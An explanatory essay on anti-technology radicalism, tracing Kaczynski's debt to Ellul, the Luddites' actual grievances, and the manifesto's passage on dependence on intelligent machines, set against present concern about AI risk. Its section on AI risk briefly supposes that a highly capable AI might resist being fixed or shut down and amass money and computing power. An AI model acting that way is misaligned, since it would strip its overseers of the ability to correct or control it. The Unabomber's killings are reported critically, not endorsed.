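# Anti-technology radicalism and its overlap with concern about AI risk

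## What is anti-technology radicalism, and how does it differ from concern about AI risk?

Anti-technology radicalism is the view that modern technology forms a single harmful system that people cannot reform and must therefore bring down, by violence or otherwise. Its best-known advocate is Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Concern about AI risk is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently disempower it, and people who hold this view usually welcome technology in general. The two views overlap in a passage by Kaczynski on how people might drift into depending on intelligent machines, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the passage before learning who had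 written it. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but still found "some merit in the reasoning".

Joy found this hard to admit. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, and Joy felt he could have been the next target. He also didn't share Kaczynski's general outlook. Kaczynski begins his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race", whereas Joy wrote that the same revolution "has immeasurably improved everyone's life". The two men agreed about a paragraph on machines but disagreed about nearly everything else, so it matters to say exactly what each of them opposes.

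### Three attitudes to technology

Anti-technology radicals believe that only the end of industrial society would resolve their complaint. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes their view of technology as a self-sustaining "mega-machine" in which every part depends on the others and human beings are cogs. If this view is right, society cannot keep medicine while getting rid of surveillance, so reform is a waste of effort. Kaczynski, who took much of the idea from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, called this machine the technological system. In his manifesto, quoted in *20 Years Later* (Barnett, 2015), he wanted a revolution against the "economic and technological basis" of society, not against governments as such. Researchers and officials use the term "anti-technology extremism" more narrowly, for violence or support for violence against technology and the people who build it,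 since a person can hold the radical view without ever harming anyone.

Other people resist a particular technology, or the terms on which an employer, a company or a government imposes it, and would stop objecting if the terms improved. The classic example is the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s. Since about 1990, some critics of technology have taken them as a model and called themselves neo-Luddites. Much of today's opposition to data centres is also of this kind. Lubrano describes a large part of it as non-violent and as a response to the buildings' social and environmental harm.

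People who fear losing control of advanced AI have a narrower objection than anti-technology radicals do. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, collects signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong public support for it. The institute also promotes "trustworthy AI" that "amplifies human potential". A radical could not accept the conditions for lifting the ban in good faith, because radicals believe a safe and popular superintelligence would only strengthen the technological system.

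Neither fear of catastrophe nor violence is unique to anti-technology radicalism. Lubrano counts a perceived threat to humanity's existence among the usual grounds of anti-technology extremism, but also lists existential risk from AI among the genuine concerns of people who act within the law. The Luddites murdered a mill owner, though their demands were about wages and work.

### The Luddites

The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, broke machines in the textile districts of the English Midlands and North, mostly between 1811 and 1816. The machine-breaking started among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on frames they often rented from merchants called hosiers. These men worked machines for a living, and the stocking frame had been in use for about two hundred years.

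According to Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, the knitters were angry about the use of wide frames to produce cheap material, which the hosiers had cut and sewn into shoddy stockings, and about the hiring of workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Their first move was close to a negotiation. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, knitters at the village of Arnold disabled frames in February and early March 1811 by removing the jack-wires, which they left in local churches as "hostages" to be returned once the hosiers paid fair prices and employed properly apprenticed men. The hosiers did not agree, and on 11 March a crowd smashed about 60 frames. That November, at Bulwell, a group forced its way into a hosier's house after one of the attackers was shot dead. They destroyed the furniture and all the wide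 frames but did not touch the ordinary ones.

A Nottingham magistrate, Robert Baker, saw the same pattern at the time. In a letter of February 1812, which appears in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, he told the government that resentment against hosiers who paid below the usual price had been "the leading feature" of the attacks. He said the frame-breakers seldom took other property and had recently returned some cloth that one of them had carried off. But Baker admitted that he could find no motive for some attacks, and a reward poster from the same winter concerns five frames near Nottingham whose operators certified that they were working at full price.

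Further north, the dispute was more directly about the machines themselves. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked the shearing frames that let less skilled workers do the job. In Lancashire the main targets were steam-powered looms, and the attacks overlapped with food riots. In April 1812 the defenders of Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire repelled an assault in which two Luddites died, and a group of croppers later murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. By then Parliament had raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death, and the authorities executed 17 men the following year. The government also sent 12,000 troops, a bigger army than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* puts the number of stocking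 frames destroyed between 1811 and 1817 at about a thousand.

These workers had few legal options. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, an act of 1799 had forbidden trade unions and collective bargaining. Parliament had also spent decades repealing older laws on wages and apprenticeship, and in 1809 it repealed the rule against hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades. Weavers responded with mass petitions, one of which supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures, but they achieved little. Meanwhile, war with France had closed export markets, and food was expensive.

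For a long time historians treated Luddism as a blind revolt against progress. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) quoted a 1950 book that still described it as pointless and frenzied, and argued that people had practical reasons for wrecking machines. Knitters worked in scattered cottages, had no strike funds and could not easily stop a neighbour from carrying on at a lower rate. Breaking the frames guaranteed that work stopped. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot" and traced it back through the eighteenth century, among miners as well as weavers. He acknowledged that some workers hated new labour-saving machines, but found the hostility weaker and more selective than legend had it. In 1778–80, for instance, Lancashire crowds destroyed large spinning jennies suited only to factories and spared those with 24 spindles or fewer.

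Later historians have mostly built on this. Binfield writes that the Luddites were not "universally technophobes" and points out that the movement faded as the government lifted its trade restrictions, some employers made concessions, food prices eased, and spies and soldiers put pressure on it. Lower food prices and concessions on trade and employment would not have satisfied people who opposed machinery itself. The case that the Luddites were not against machinery is strongest for the Midlands. Hobsbawm noted that the croppers fought new machines more persistently than other trades did, because as highly skilled men they still had the power to resist. But the croppers were defending a craft and had no programme for a world without industry. Joy's description of Kaczynski as "clearly a Luddite" uses the popular sense of the word and is wrong in the historical sense.

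### The Unabomber

Kaczynski had taught at the University of California at Berkeley before he settled in a small cabin near Lincoln, Montana. His first bomb exploded at a Chicago university in 1978. His early targets were universities and airlines, which is where the FBI got its code name for the case, UNABOM. He killed three people: Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop in Sacramento; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* lists the president of United Airlines, a secretary at Vanderbilt University and Gelernter among the injured. Computer scientists were only some of his victims, and his choice of targets fits a campaign against industrial society as a whole much better than one against intelligent machines.

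By September 1995, Kaczynski's 16 bombings had killed three people and injured 23, or 24 according to the FBI's later history. That June, still unidentified, he had sent his manifesto of about 35,000 words to *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the magazine *Penthouse*. *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (McFadden, 1995) reports that he offered to stop trying to kill people if either newspaper printed the full text within three months and three yearly sequels after it, though he did not promise to stop destroying property. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh recommended publication for public safety. The two publishers jointly agreed and shared the cost, and on 19 September the *Post* alone printed the full text, as a separate section. Donald Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, said, "Neither paper has any journalistic reason to print this."

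The decision led to his capture. Thousands of people suggested suspects after publication, including David Kaczynski, who suspected his brother Ted and gave investigators letters and papers Ted had written. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), a comparison of the language showed that the same man had almost certainly written those papers and the manifesto, which helped investigators get a search warrant. Agents arrested Ted Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and went to prison for life.

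Publication also brought the manifesto readers it would hardly have reached otherwise, and Kaczynski had counted on that. He writes in it that if he had never done anything violent, a publisher would probably have rejected it, and that to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people". He wrote "we" to pretend that he belonged to a group.

Scholars still disagree about how to classify Kaczynski. Barnett reads the manifesto as radical environmentalism, an attempt to stir up people who already wanted to defend wild nature by force. Lubrano considers that a common misclassification, and the passages Barnett quotes tend to support Lubrano. Kaczynski says that an ideology must be for something as well as against something, and he proposes nature as the positive ideal, noting its "tremendous popular appeal". He may well have loved the Montana woods, but his main complaint was the loss of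 human autonomy. A clean and efficient industrial economy would satisfy many environmentalists but would not address that complaint.

### Concern about AI risk

The worry about AI is much more specific. Companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. Engineers train such a system on examples and rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so even after testing it they cannot be certain what aims it has picked up or whether it will act the same way outside the tests. They can notice and fix faults in a system weaker than they are, but a far more capable one with an aim they do not share might try to prevent the repair, since a shutdown would keep it from its aim. It might gather money, computing power and influence for the same reason. People could then lose control for good, or die. The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious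 or hating anyone, and a person can accept all of it while thinking well of vaccines, aircraft and most software.

In 2023, leading AI researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The call to prohibit superintelligence followed in October 2025. Its early supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and five Nobel laureates. The institute's count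 has since reached 134,015 signatures.

Some of the people most alarmed about AI in 2026 build it. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Well-known researchers backed the warning within days, including Paul Christiano, a long-standing specialist in AI safety. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The unease extends well beyond those who resign or sign letters. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,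 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Researchers can want a slowdown for other reasons, such as jobs or misuse, so the survey does not show how many expect a catastrophe.

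## What did Jacques Ellul argue, and what did the Unabomber take from him?

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and Protestant theologian who argued that modern societies have let the search for the most efficient method take over every part of life, and that nobody now controls the process. Kaczynski took from him the idea that technology is a single system beyond human control. He left out Ellul's Christianity and opposition to violence, and added a theory of human needs that came mostly from a zoologist and a psychologist.

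Ellul taught at the University of Bordeaux for most of his life. He recalled in Christianity Today's interview *Jacques Ellul* (1984) that the Vichy government dismissed him in 1940 because his father had never become a French citizen. The authorities arrested his father three weeks later, and Ellul and his wife spent the next four years on a small farm. He joined the resistance, and Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, honoured him for helping to save French Jews, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

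Ellul's main book on technology came out in Paris in 1954 and attracted little attention. In 1961 the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to a research centre in Santa Barbara, California, and one of the centre's staff translated it. The American publisher Alfred A. Knopf, who could not get through Ellul's French, called the project "Knopf's folly". The translation appeared in 1964 as *The Technological Society*.

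### Ellul's theory of technique

*The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964) defines "technique" as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. Machines are the clearest case, but an advertising campaign, a school's aptitude test and a sprinter's training plan are also techniques, and the book has sections on vocational guidance, propaganda, sport and medicine. Ellul also counts magic, because a magician follows a fixed formula to get a definite result from the gods. But magic never improved the way tools did, because it is harder to tell whether a failed rain ritual was a bad method or just badly performed than to see that one axe cuts better than another.

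People have always had techniques, so Ellul has to explain what changed. He mainly contrasts modern societies with classical Greece. He thinks the Greeks could have put their science to practical use but deliberately held back, a self-control he calls "an apex of civilization and intelligence". Modern societies, in his account, lack this restraint, and modern technique has several new traits: people choose methods automatically, and the methods multiply by themselves, form a unity, spread everywhere and become autonomous.

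An invented example shows how these traits fit together. Suppose the managers of a parcel warehouse time the packers and find the sequence of movements that takes the fewest seconds. The warehouse can then hardly keep using slower sequences, because it would lose business to its rivals. Ellul calls this automatism. In the passage reprinted in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), he writes that once calculation has shown which method is most efficient, "the technical movement becomes self-directing". His own example is surgery: when surgeons become able to perform a new operation, it "is not an object of choice. It simply is."

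Faster packing tires the workers and causes queues at the loading bay. Engineers respond with better benches, a conveyor and a program that schedules shifts, and each creates new problems and new opportunities for other specialists. The number of methods grows without anyone deciding that it should, which Ellul calls self-augmentation.

The new methods also depend on each other. Workers have to know how to use the scheduling program, so schools have to teach it, and faster deliveries require better roads and traffic control. Ellul concludes that techniques form a whole, and that people deceive themselves if they think they can keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. For example, the scanner that finds a lost parcel also records how long the packer spent in the toilet. Hospitals and offices then copy the warehouse's methods, and so do other countries, whatever their traditions.

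Finally, Ellul argues, efficiency becomes the only standard that counts. A kind manager, a trade unionist and a Communist factory director would all use the same timings, and would need some further method to soften the effects. Ellul calls this the autonomy of technique. He also dismisses people who want to bring technique under humane control. Whether their humanism is Communist or not, he writes, "it hardly makes any difference".

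Ellul describes a worker who comes home from a clean workplace designed to spare him fatigue. But the man has worked without a break and under constant pressure, and "nervous fatigue has replaced muscular fatigue". Looking back, he cannot find a time since adolescence when he made a decision or started a change himself. So he goes to the cinema, where for an hour he can be a hero. Ellul objects to the man's lack of any say in his own life, which better lighting and shorter hours would not fix.

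In the bleak last chapter, Ellul writes of the technical world as a whole that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He argues that people have enclosed themselves in it and find "no exit" to the natural surroundings in which they lived for hundreds of thousands of years. He considers two remedies that technicians of his day proposed. One was to build more devices, including "thinking machines", to help people cope with their technical surroundings, which Ellul dismisses as more technique. The other was to calculate what human beings need and make that the goal, which he thinks would exclude everything about people that nobody can measure. He expects the thinking machines to complete people's enclosure in the technical world, but does not suggest that they might turn on their makers.

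### When Kaczynski read Ellul

Kaczynski had read *The Technological Society* by the early 1970s, several years before his first bomb. He refers to it in a 1972 essay, "Progress Versus Liberty", according to Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, which lists documents the political theorist Sean Fleming used from the Kaczynski papers at the University of Michigan. Salon's *Revolutionary suicide* (1998) also dates his conversion to Ellul to the early 1970s, based on an essay his family gave to the FBI.

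Kaczynski's brother David said that Ted regarded Ellul's book as his "bible". The writer Doug Hill, in an essay on The Society Pages, reports that Kaczynski claimed to have known half of it already. Kaczynski told a psychiatrist who interviewed him in jail that he had been "delighted" to find someone saying what he was already thinking. He had an obvious motive for making himself sound original, but a letter he wrote in February 1969 gives the claim some support. In it, he complained to the Wilderness Society, an American conservation group, that the growing use of wild areas for recreation would bring them under scientific management until they were no longer wild.

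Kaczynski went on recommending Ellul after his arrest. In a 1998 letter, printed in Jensen and Kaczynski's *Derrick Jensen Letters*, the environmental writer Derrick Jensen told Kaczynski that one of his lawyers had mentioned his advice to read Ellul. Later, in *Forward to Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski wrote that Joy and others were mainly concerned with physical disaster and with machines replacing people, while Ellul and the American critic Lewis Mumford had discussed the disaster for human dignity. This is a fair description of Ellul, and it suggests that Kaczynski knew Ellul's complaint differed from Joy's.

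It is uncertain whether Kaczynski and Ellul ever wrote to each other. Mosaic quotes the commentator Stephen Hayward as saying that Kaczynski "had even corresponded with Jacques Ellul", but the quotation gives no date and cites no letter. Encyc lists letters from Kaczynski to several other people, but none to or from Ellul. That list is far from complete, and most of the Michigan correspondence dates from after Kaczynski's arrest in 1996, when Ellul was already dead. An exchange in the 1970s is quite possible, but it would take a letter to support the claim.

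### The three academics behind the manifesto

Fleming has done the most detailed work on where the manifesto's ideas came from. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes his conclusion that Kaczynski drew on three well-known academics: Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. It also quotes his reconstruction of the manifesto's argument in five steps:

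1. Modern technology forms an indivisible system that perpetuates itself and is not under human control.
2. Human beings are biologically and psychologically unsuited to life in a technological society.
3. If the system continues to develop, it will inevitably destroy humanity or subordinate it completely.
4. Since nobody can control the system, nobody can reform it, and only a revolution that overthrows it can avert the catastrophe.
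5. Left-wing activism is a false rebellion that distracts people from the problem of technology.

Kaczynski's claim that the system cannot be controlled comes from Ellul, and it combines most of the traits Ellul attributed to technology in one sentence. Kaczynski also kept Ellul's broad definition of technology. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Fleming notes that "the system" in the manifesto covers refrigerators and computers but also methods of advertising and management. Kaczynski repeats Ellul's point about the unity of technology when he argues in *Industrial Society and Its Future* that people cannot keep the good parts of technology without the bad. His example is modern medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing.

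The claim that people are unsuited to this life comes mainly from Morris and Seligman. In *The Human Zoo* (1969), Morris compared city-dwellers to captive animals, which have food and safety and so must find other ways to occupy themselves. In Seligman's earlier experiments, dogs that could not escape electric shocks later failed to escape them even when they could. In *Helplessness* (1975), he proposed that people who learn that their actions make no difference can become depressed in a similar way. Kaczynski took notes on that book.

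Kaczynski drew on these sources to develop his idea of the "power process", the supposed human need to set goals and reach them by one's own effort. Hunter-gatherers met this need by finding food and shelter. Industry has made survival easy in rich countries, so people take up "surrogate activities" such as sport, hobbies, scientific research and activism, which he thought could not fully satisfy them. He also argued that modern societies drill people so thoroughly in moral rules that they feel powerless, an idea Fleming traces to a fourth academic, the French biologist René Dubos. Kaczynski blamed these conditions for much of the depression, anxiety and addiction in modern life.

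Ellul's worker at the cinema has much in common with Kaczynski's frustrated modern man, and Ellul also wrote that people were losing the surroundings to which they had adapted. But the two men explain the unhappiness differently. Ellul thought that technique harms the human spirit and leaves people no room for free decisions. Kaczynski's explanation is evolutionary, so anyone can test it against evidence about hunter-gatherers and mental health, which makes it clearer than Ellul's and easier to refute.

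The remaining steps draw less on the three academics. Ellul had argued that technique absorbs the political movements that resist it, and Kaczynski had read his books on revolution and propaganda, so Kaczynski's contempt for false rebellion probably comes partly from Ellul. Ellul, however, was on the left himself and counted Marx among his main influences. Kaczynski extended Ellul's pessimism into a prediction of catastrophe. He also added the call for revolution, at least as a conclusion from Ellul's theory.

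### Was Kaczynski an environmental terrorist?

Kaczynski did not get environmentalist ideas from any of the four academics, which matters to a dispute that has run since his arrest over whether he was an environmentalist. Researchers on political violence have found that environmental activists often damage property but almost never kill. A study of 11,562 illegal incidents associated with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010 found only four fatal attacks. Kaczynski carried out three of them, and the fourth was the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal rights activist who said he had acted to protect Muslims. If Kaczynski was not an environmentalist, the main apparent exception to the researchers' finding disappears.

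Fleming tested the label against Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters, asking whether his ideas came from environmentalist writers and whether they fitted together as environmentalists' ideas do. He disagrees with some earlier critics who saw Kaczynski's talk of "wild nature" as a trick to win supporters. The idea appears in the 1969 letter, and Kaczynski borrowed his definition of wildness from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. Prosecutors questioned Kaczynski's sincerity by citing a journal passage where he admits to throwing cans in logged-over woods, but even that passage echoes a novel that radical environmentalists loved.

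But nearly everything else points away from environmentalism. Kaczynski had not heard of Earth First!, the leading radical environmentalist group of his time, until about 1987, after almost a decade of sending bombs. He read its journal and apparently used another radical publication to pick some of his targets. In an essay addressed to Earth First! members, he urged them to give at least half of their journal to subjects such as genetic engineering, computers and propaganda. He also saw nature as a violent struggle for survival, whereas radical environmentalists tend to stress cooperation between species and the sanctity of life.

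Fleming's most persuasive argument is that Kaczynski would have wanted to destroy the technological system even if it solved environmental problems. A radical environmentalist might come to support technology that solved climate change and protected the wilderness. Kaczynski admitted in the manifesto that people might one day solve environmental problems through a rational plan, but he saw planned management of nature as the opposite of wildness. Fleming therefore calls him an anti-tech terrorist. Some of the evidence about what Kaczynski had read comes from his own later statements, which could be self-serving, though Fleming found nothing in the archive that contradicts them. The case against the environmentalist label looks strong, and it supports Lubrano's view over Barnett's.

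### Where Kaczynski broke with Ellul

Ellul was an anarchist as well as a Christian. Kaczynski also called himself an anarchist, but he did not get this from Ellul. He had read none of Ellul's books on anarchism when he wrote the manifesto. He told *The New York Times* in 1995 that he had chosen the word because he needed some label, and he later called the choice "a big, big mistake".

Kaczynski first disagreed with Ellul's view that a person could not live freely in isolation in the modern world. According to Salon's interpretation, he moved to Montana partly to prove Ellul wrong. Living there did not prove his point, because he came to believe that no cabin could keep industrial society out.

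They also disagreed about violence. In *Violence* (1969), Ellul argued that violence belongs to the realm of necessity, where people act because they feel they must, and that Christians should refuse it because their faith calls them to freedom. He thought violence follows regular laws: people who start using it cannot easily stop, it provokes more violence, and those who use it always try to justify themselves. He acknowledged that the oppressed had reason to be violent, but he denied that their violence could produce a just or free society.

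A bomber who picks his method because it gets results is thinking in the way Ellul deplored in his theory of technique. Kaczynski was arguing about effective means when he wrote in the manifesto that the killings were necessary to make a lasting impression, and when he planned a revolution led by a small, committed core.

Ellul said in *The Technological Society* that he was offering only a diagnosis. He had no plan for dismantling industry, and his religious hope did not depend on one. Kaczynski demanded an end to the whole system and told Jensen in 1998 that he wanted this "regardless of the cost".

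### Does Ellul's theory lead to Kaczynski's conclusion?

Ellul's ideas can lead quickly to the Unabomber's. Ellul's premises make reform look hopeless, and readers who share them may feel that people must either submit or bring the whole system down.

However, the same premises count against revolution. If technique absorbs everyone who resists it, it should also absorb revolutionaries, since they need organisation, propaganda and weapons. Kaczynski argued that the system still has weaknesses that a determined minority could exploit until it collapses. Ellul shared his belief that technology is too strong to reform, but not his belief that it is weak enough to destroy. Salon points out that Kaczynski had to turn to other thinkers for that part of his argument.

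Kaczynski's case against technology also depends on a value judgement, because someone can accept that technology is autonomous and still welcome it. Kevin Kelly, a writer who is enthusiastic about technology, agrees with Kaczynski that it behaves like an organism and pursues its own expansion, but thinks this increases human freedom. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen identifies the value judgement as the decisive step. He reads Kaczynski as assuming that any bombed-out world, however much suffering it takes to get there, is better than any future technological civilisation. Ellul's account of technique does not support so extreme a ranking.

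Other admirers of Ellul did not draw that conclusion either. The American monk Thomas Merton read *The Technological Society* in his hermitage in 1964 and found it "full of firecrackers", according to Thompson's *Full of Firecrackers*. Merton thought that people who resisted the technological society might be wrong, but that those who went along with all its excesses were "hardly right". Even some opponents of industrial society wanted a careful retreat. Fulano (1996), in *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, wrote of "carefully backing our way out of the labyrinth" and of preserving what was perishing.

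Critics have long accused Ellul of fatalism. According to Matlack's *Confronting the Technological Society* (2014), participants at a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara discussed one of Ellul's essays, and the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but complained that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Many philosophers of technology have similarly objected that Ellul treats an abstraction as if it were alive and had a will.

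Hill replies on The Society Pages that Ellul's definition of technique includes human beings, and that the system would collapse without their assent. Ellul made a similar point in his foreword to the American edition. He described the course events would take if people did nothing, but allowed that it could change if enough of them became aware of the threat and asserted their freedom, or if God intervened. His account of the Greeks also suggests that people can hold technique back, since he describes a civilisation that once did.

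Langdon Winner, an American political theorist and one of Ellul's strongest defenders, thinks people can learn from Ellul's vision without adopting his peculiarities. Hill quotes Winner's view that *The Technological Society* is "a wholesale catalog of assertions and illustrations" more than a worked-out theory. Winner's own book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), suggests that people should sometimes disconnect a technical system on purpose to find out how much they have come to depend on it and whether they want it back.

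Ellul's defenders are right about his intentions, but his critics have a point about his prose. He writes that nobody can check or guide technique, which allows no exceptions, but there are many. Legislatures have banned child labour and limited working hours, and doctors decline operations they know how to perform. Ellul could answer that such limits are also techniques, but then no evidence could count against his theory. The theory works better as a description of a strong pressure that people resist with difficulty and sometimes successfully. On that reading, it gives people a reason to argue about particular technologies, and Kaczynski's case for destroying all of them loses its main premise.

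## What did the Unabomber manifesto say about machines taking over human decisions?

Kaczynski argued that people might depend so heavily on intelligent machines that they would have to accept all the machines' decisions, even though nobody had chosen to give up control. If people kept control, he expected that a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need everyone else. Like Ellul, he did not imagine machines rebelling against their makers.

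The argument takes up only four numbered paragraphs, 171 to 174, in the text that The Washington Post (1995) printed. Kaczynski had just argued that industrial society might break down within 40 to 100 years, and he now asked what would happen if it survived. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Industrial society gets through its present troubles and comes to run smoothly.
2. Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can.
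3. Large, organised systems of machines then do all the work, and nobody needs human effort.
4. Either people let the machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control over them.
5. If the machines decide, nobody can guess how they will behave, and humanity is at their mercy.
6. If people keep control, a small elite controls the large systems of machines, and the rest of humanity becomes superfluous.
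7. The elite then kills the rest, gets them to have so few children that they die out, or looks after them like domestic animals.

The first two steps are suppositions. Kaczynski did not claim that the computer scientists would succeed, and he also discussed what would happen if they failed.

### How people could lose control without giving it up

Kaczynski argued that machines could end up with all the power without anyone being foolish enough to hand it to them. As society grew more complicated and machines more intelligent, he wrote, people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better. Eventually, the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently. People could not then turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

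Suppose the engineers running a national electricity grid let a program decide which power stations to use. It makes fewer mistakes than they do, so they stop checking its choices. Over the years, planners connect millions of solar panels, batteries and cars that only the program can keep in balance, and the last engineers who could run the grid by hand retire. Their successors can still switch the program off, but doing so would cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

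Kaczynski argued that a technology that begins as an option often becomes a necessity. His earlier example was the car. Nobody needed one when cars were new, but then cities spread out and most people ended up living too far from work to walk. He thought intelligent machines would be an extreme case of the same process.

Kaczynski's argument is weakest where it moves from depending on machines to obeying them. People who cannot live without electricity can still replace one program with another or limit what it may do. They lose that power only if they can no longer tell good decisions from bad ones. Kaczynski says that people will be unable to make the decisions themselves, but someone who cannot make a decision may still be able to judge its results. A patient who could never perform an operation can still tell whether the pain has gone. For his conclusion to follow, he must also assume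 that the results will become too hard to judge, or that the machines' mistakes will show up too late to correct.

If people kept control of the machines, Kaczynski thought the danger would come from a small elite. The average man might still control his own car or personal computer, but the elite would run the large systems, as he thought it already did, with better methods of controlling the masses and no need for their work. He did not consider that voters might share out the machines' output or place legal limits on the elite. He probably would not have trusted such limits, since he thought people's freedom depends more on their society's technology than on its laws. He believed, for example, that New England's Indian monarchies and Italian cities under dictators had left people freer than modern democracies do, partly because their rulers had no organised police or surveillance cameras.

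### The prediction and the value judgement

Kaczynski's third possibility, in which an elite of "soft-hearted liberals" looks after everyone, is harder to assess than extermination, which almost everyone would call a disaster. People would have all they needed, children would grow up in healthy conditions, and everyone would have a hobby. Anyone who was dissatisfied would get "treatment". Kaczynski admits these people might be happy but says they would not be free.

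Kaczynski assumes that the elite would use biology or psychology to remove people's need for the power process or divert it into harmless pastimes. If this worked, nobody would feel frustrated, so that need cannot fully explain his objection to the elite's rule. He must also think that freedom matters even to people who do not miss it. He seems to believe this, since he writes elsewhere in the manifesto that propaganda that made people content to have decisions made for them would still be "demeaning". Many readers will agree, but he gives no argument for it.

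The prediction about losing control does not depend on this judgement or on the power process. Someone who cares only about health and safety could accept the prediction and worry that the machines might make a terrible decision that nobody could reverse.

### From the machine passage to revolution

Kaczynski's case for revolution does not depend on intelligent machines. If computer scientists failed to build them, he expected simpler machines to put the less able out of work, while employers demanded more and more training and obedience from the rest. He thought people might instead keep busy with unimportant services such as shining each other's shoes, which he called a "thoroughly contemptible" end for the human race. He acknowledged other possibilities but could think of no plausible one that was more attractive. He concluded that people should "dump the whole stinking system" and accept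 whatever followed.

A list of bad futures does not justify that conclusion. If intelligent machines are the problem, people could ban them and keep everything else. Kaczynski needs at least three more premises to reach it.

Kaczynski's argument depends on the claim that nobody can remove the dangerous part of the technological system and keep the rest. He argued that medicine depends on the other sciences, and that good inventions bring evils of their own. For example, he thought a cure for diabetes would let people with a genetic tendency to the disease have as many children as anyone else, and that the genes would spread until society had to adopt eugenics or genetic engineering.

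Kaczynski's argument also depends on reform being impossible. He offered several principles of history as "rules of thumb", including that small changes to a long-term trend soon wear off and that large ones alter the whole of society unpredictably. He compared technology to a strong man who keeps demanding his weak neighbour's land and each time settles for half of what he asked, until he owns all of it. He also argued that reformers tire and relax after a victory while scientists keep working, and that any law will break down sooner or later. He even thought that overthrowing the whole system would be easier than permanently restricting one technology, because people will make sacrifices for a revolution but not for a regulation.

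Finally, Kaczynski's argument requires that collapse be better than the survival of industrial society. He admitted that many people would die in a sudden breakdown, because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology, but he offered three answers. First, he argued that revolutionaries could succeed only if the system was already failing, and that an earlier collapse might be smaller than a later one. Second, he claimed that freedom and dignity matter more, at least to some people, than a long life. Third, he argued that nobody can be sure the survival of industrial society would cause less suffering than its end.

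### What Kaczynski added in 2016

Critics of Ellul had complained that he treated technology as if it had a will. *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2016) explains the growth of technology by natural selection among competing organisations, which does not require technology to have a will. Kaczynski developed this theory in prison and had already set out the idea in his essay *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011).

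Kaczynski defines a "self-propagating system" as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing or by producing new systems like itself. Examples include animals, wolf packs, companies, churches and nations. He asks the reader to imagine a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land can feed more people and raise a larger army, so it defeats its more careful neighbours. Eventually only the reckless kingdoms remain, and they all collapse when the trees are gone. This can happen without any ruler wanting it. When Kaczynski writes that a system "pursues" an advantage, he means any behaviour that produces one, intended or not.

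Kaczynski builds the theory from seven propositions. Natural selection produces systems with ever subtler ways of surviving (1). It favours those that seek power now and ignore the distant future (2), and it makes smaller systems dependent on the larger ones they belong to (3). Transport and communications limit how far a system can reach (4), and some human groups will expand to about that limit (5). Since transport and communications now span the globe, some systems do too (6), and a few of them come to hold most of the power (7). He expects these dominant systems to fight over the planet until they wreck it, perhaps leaving only some of the simplest organisms alive.

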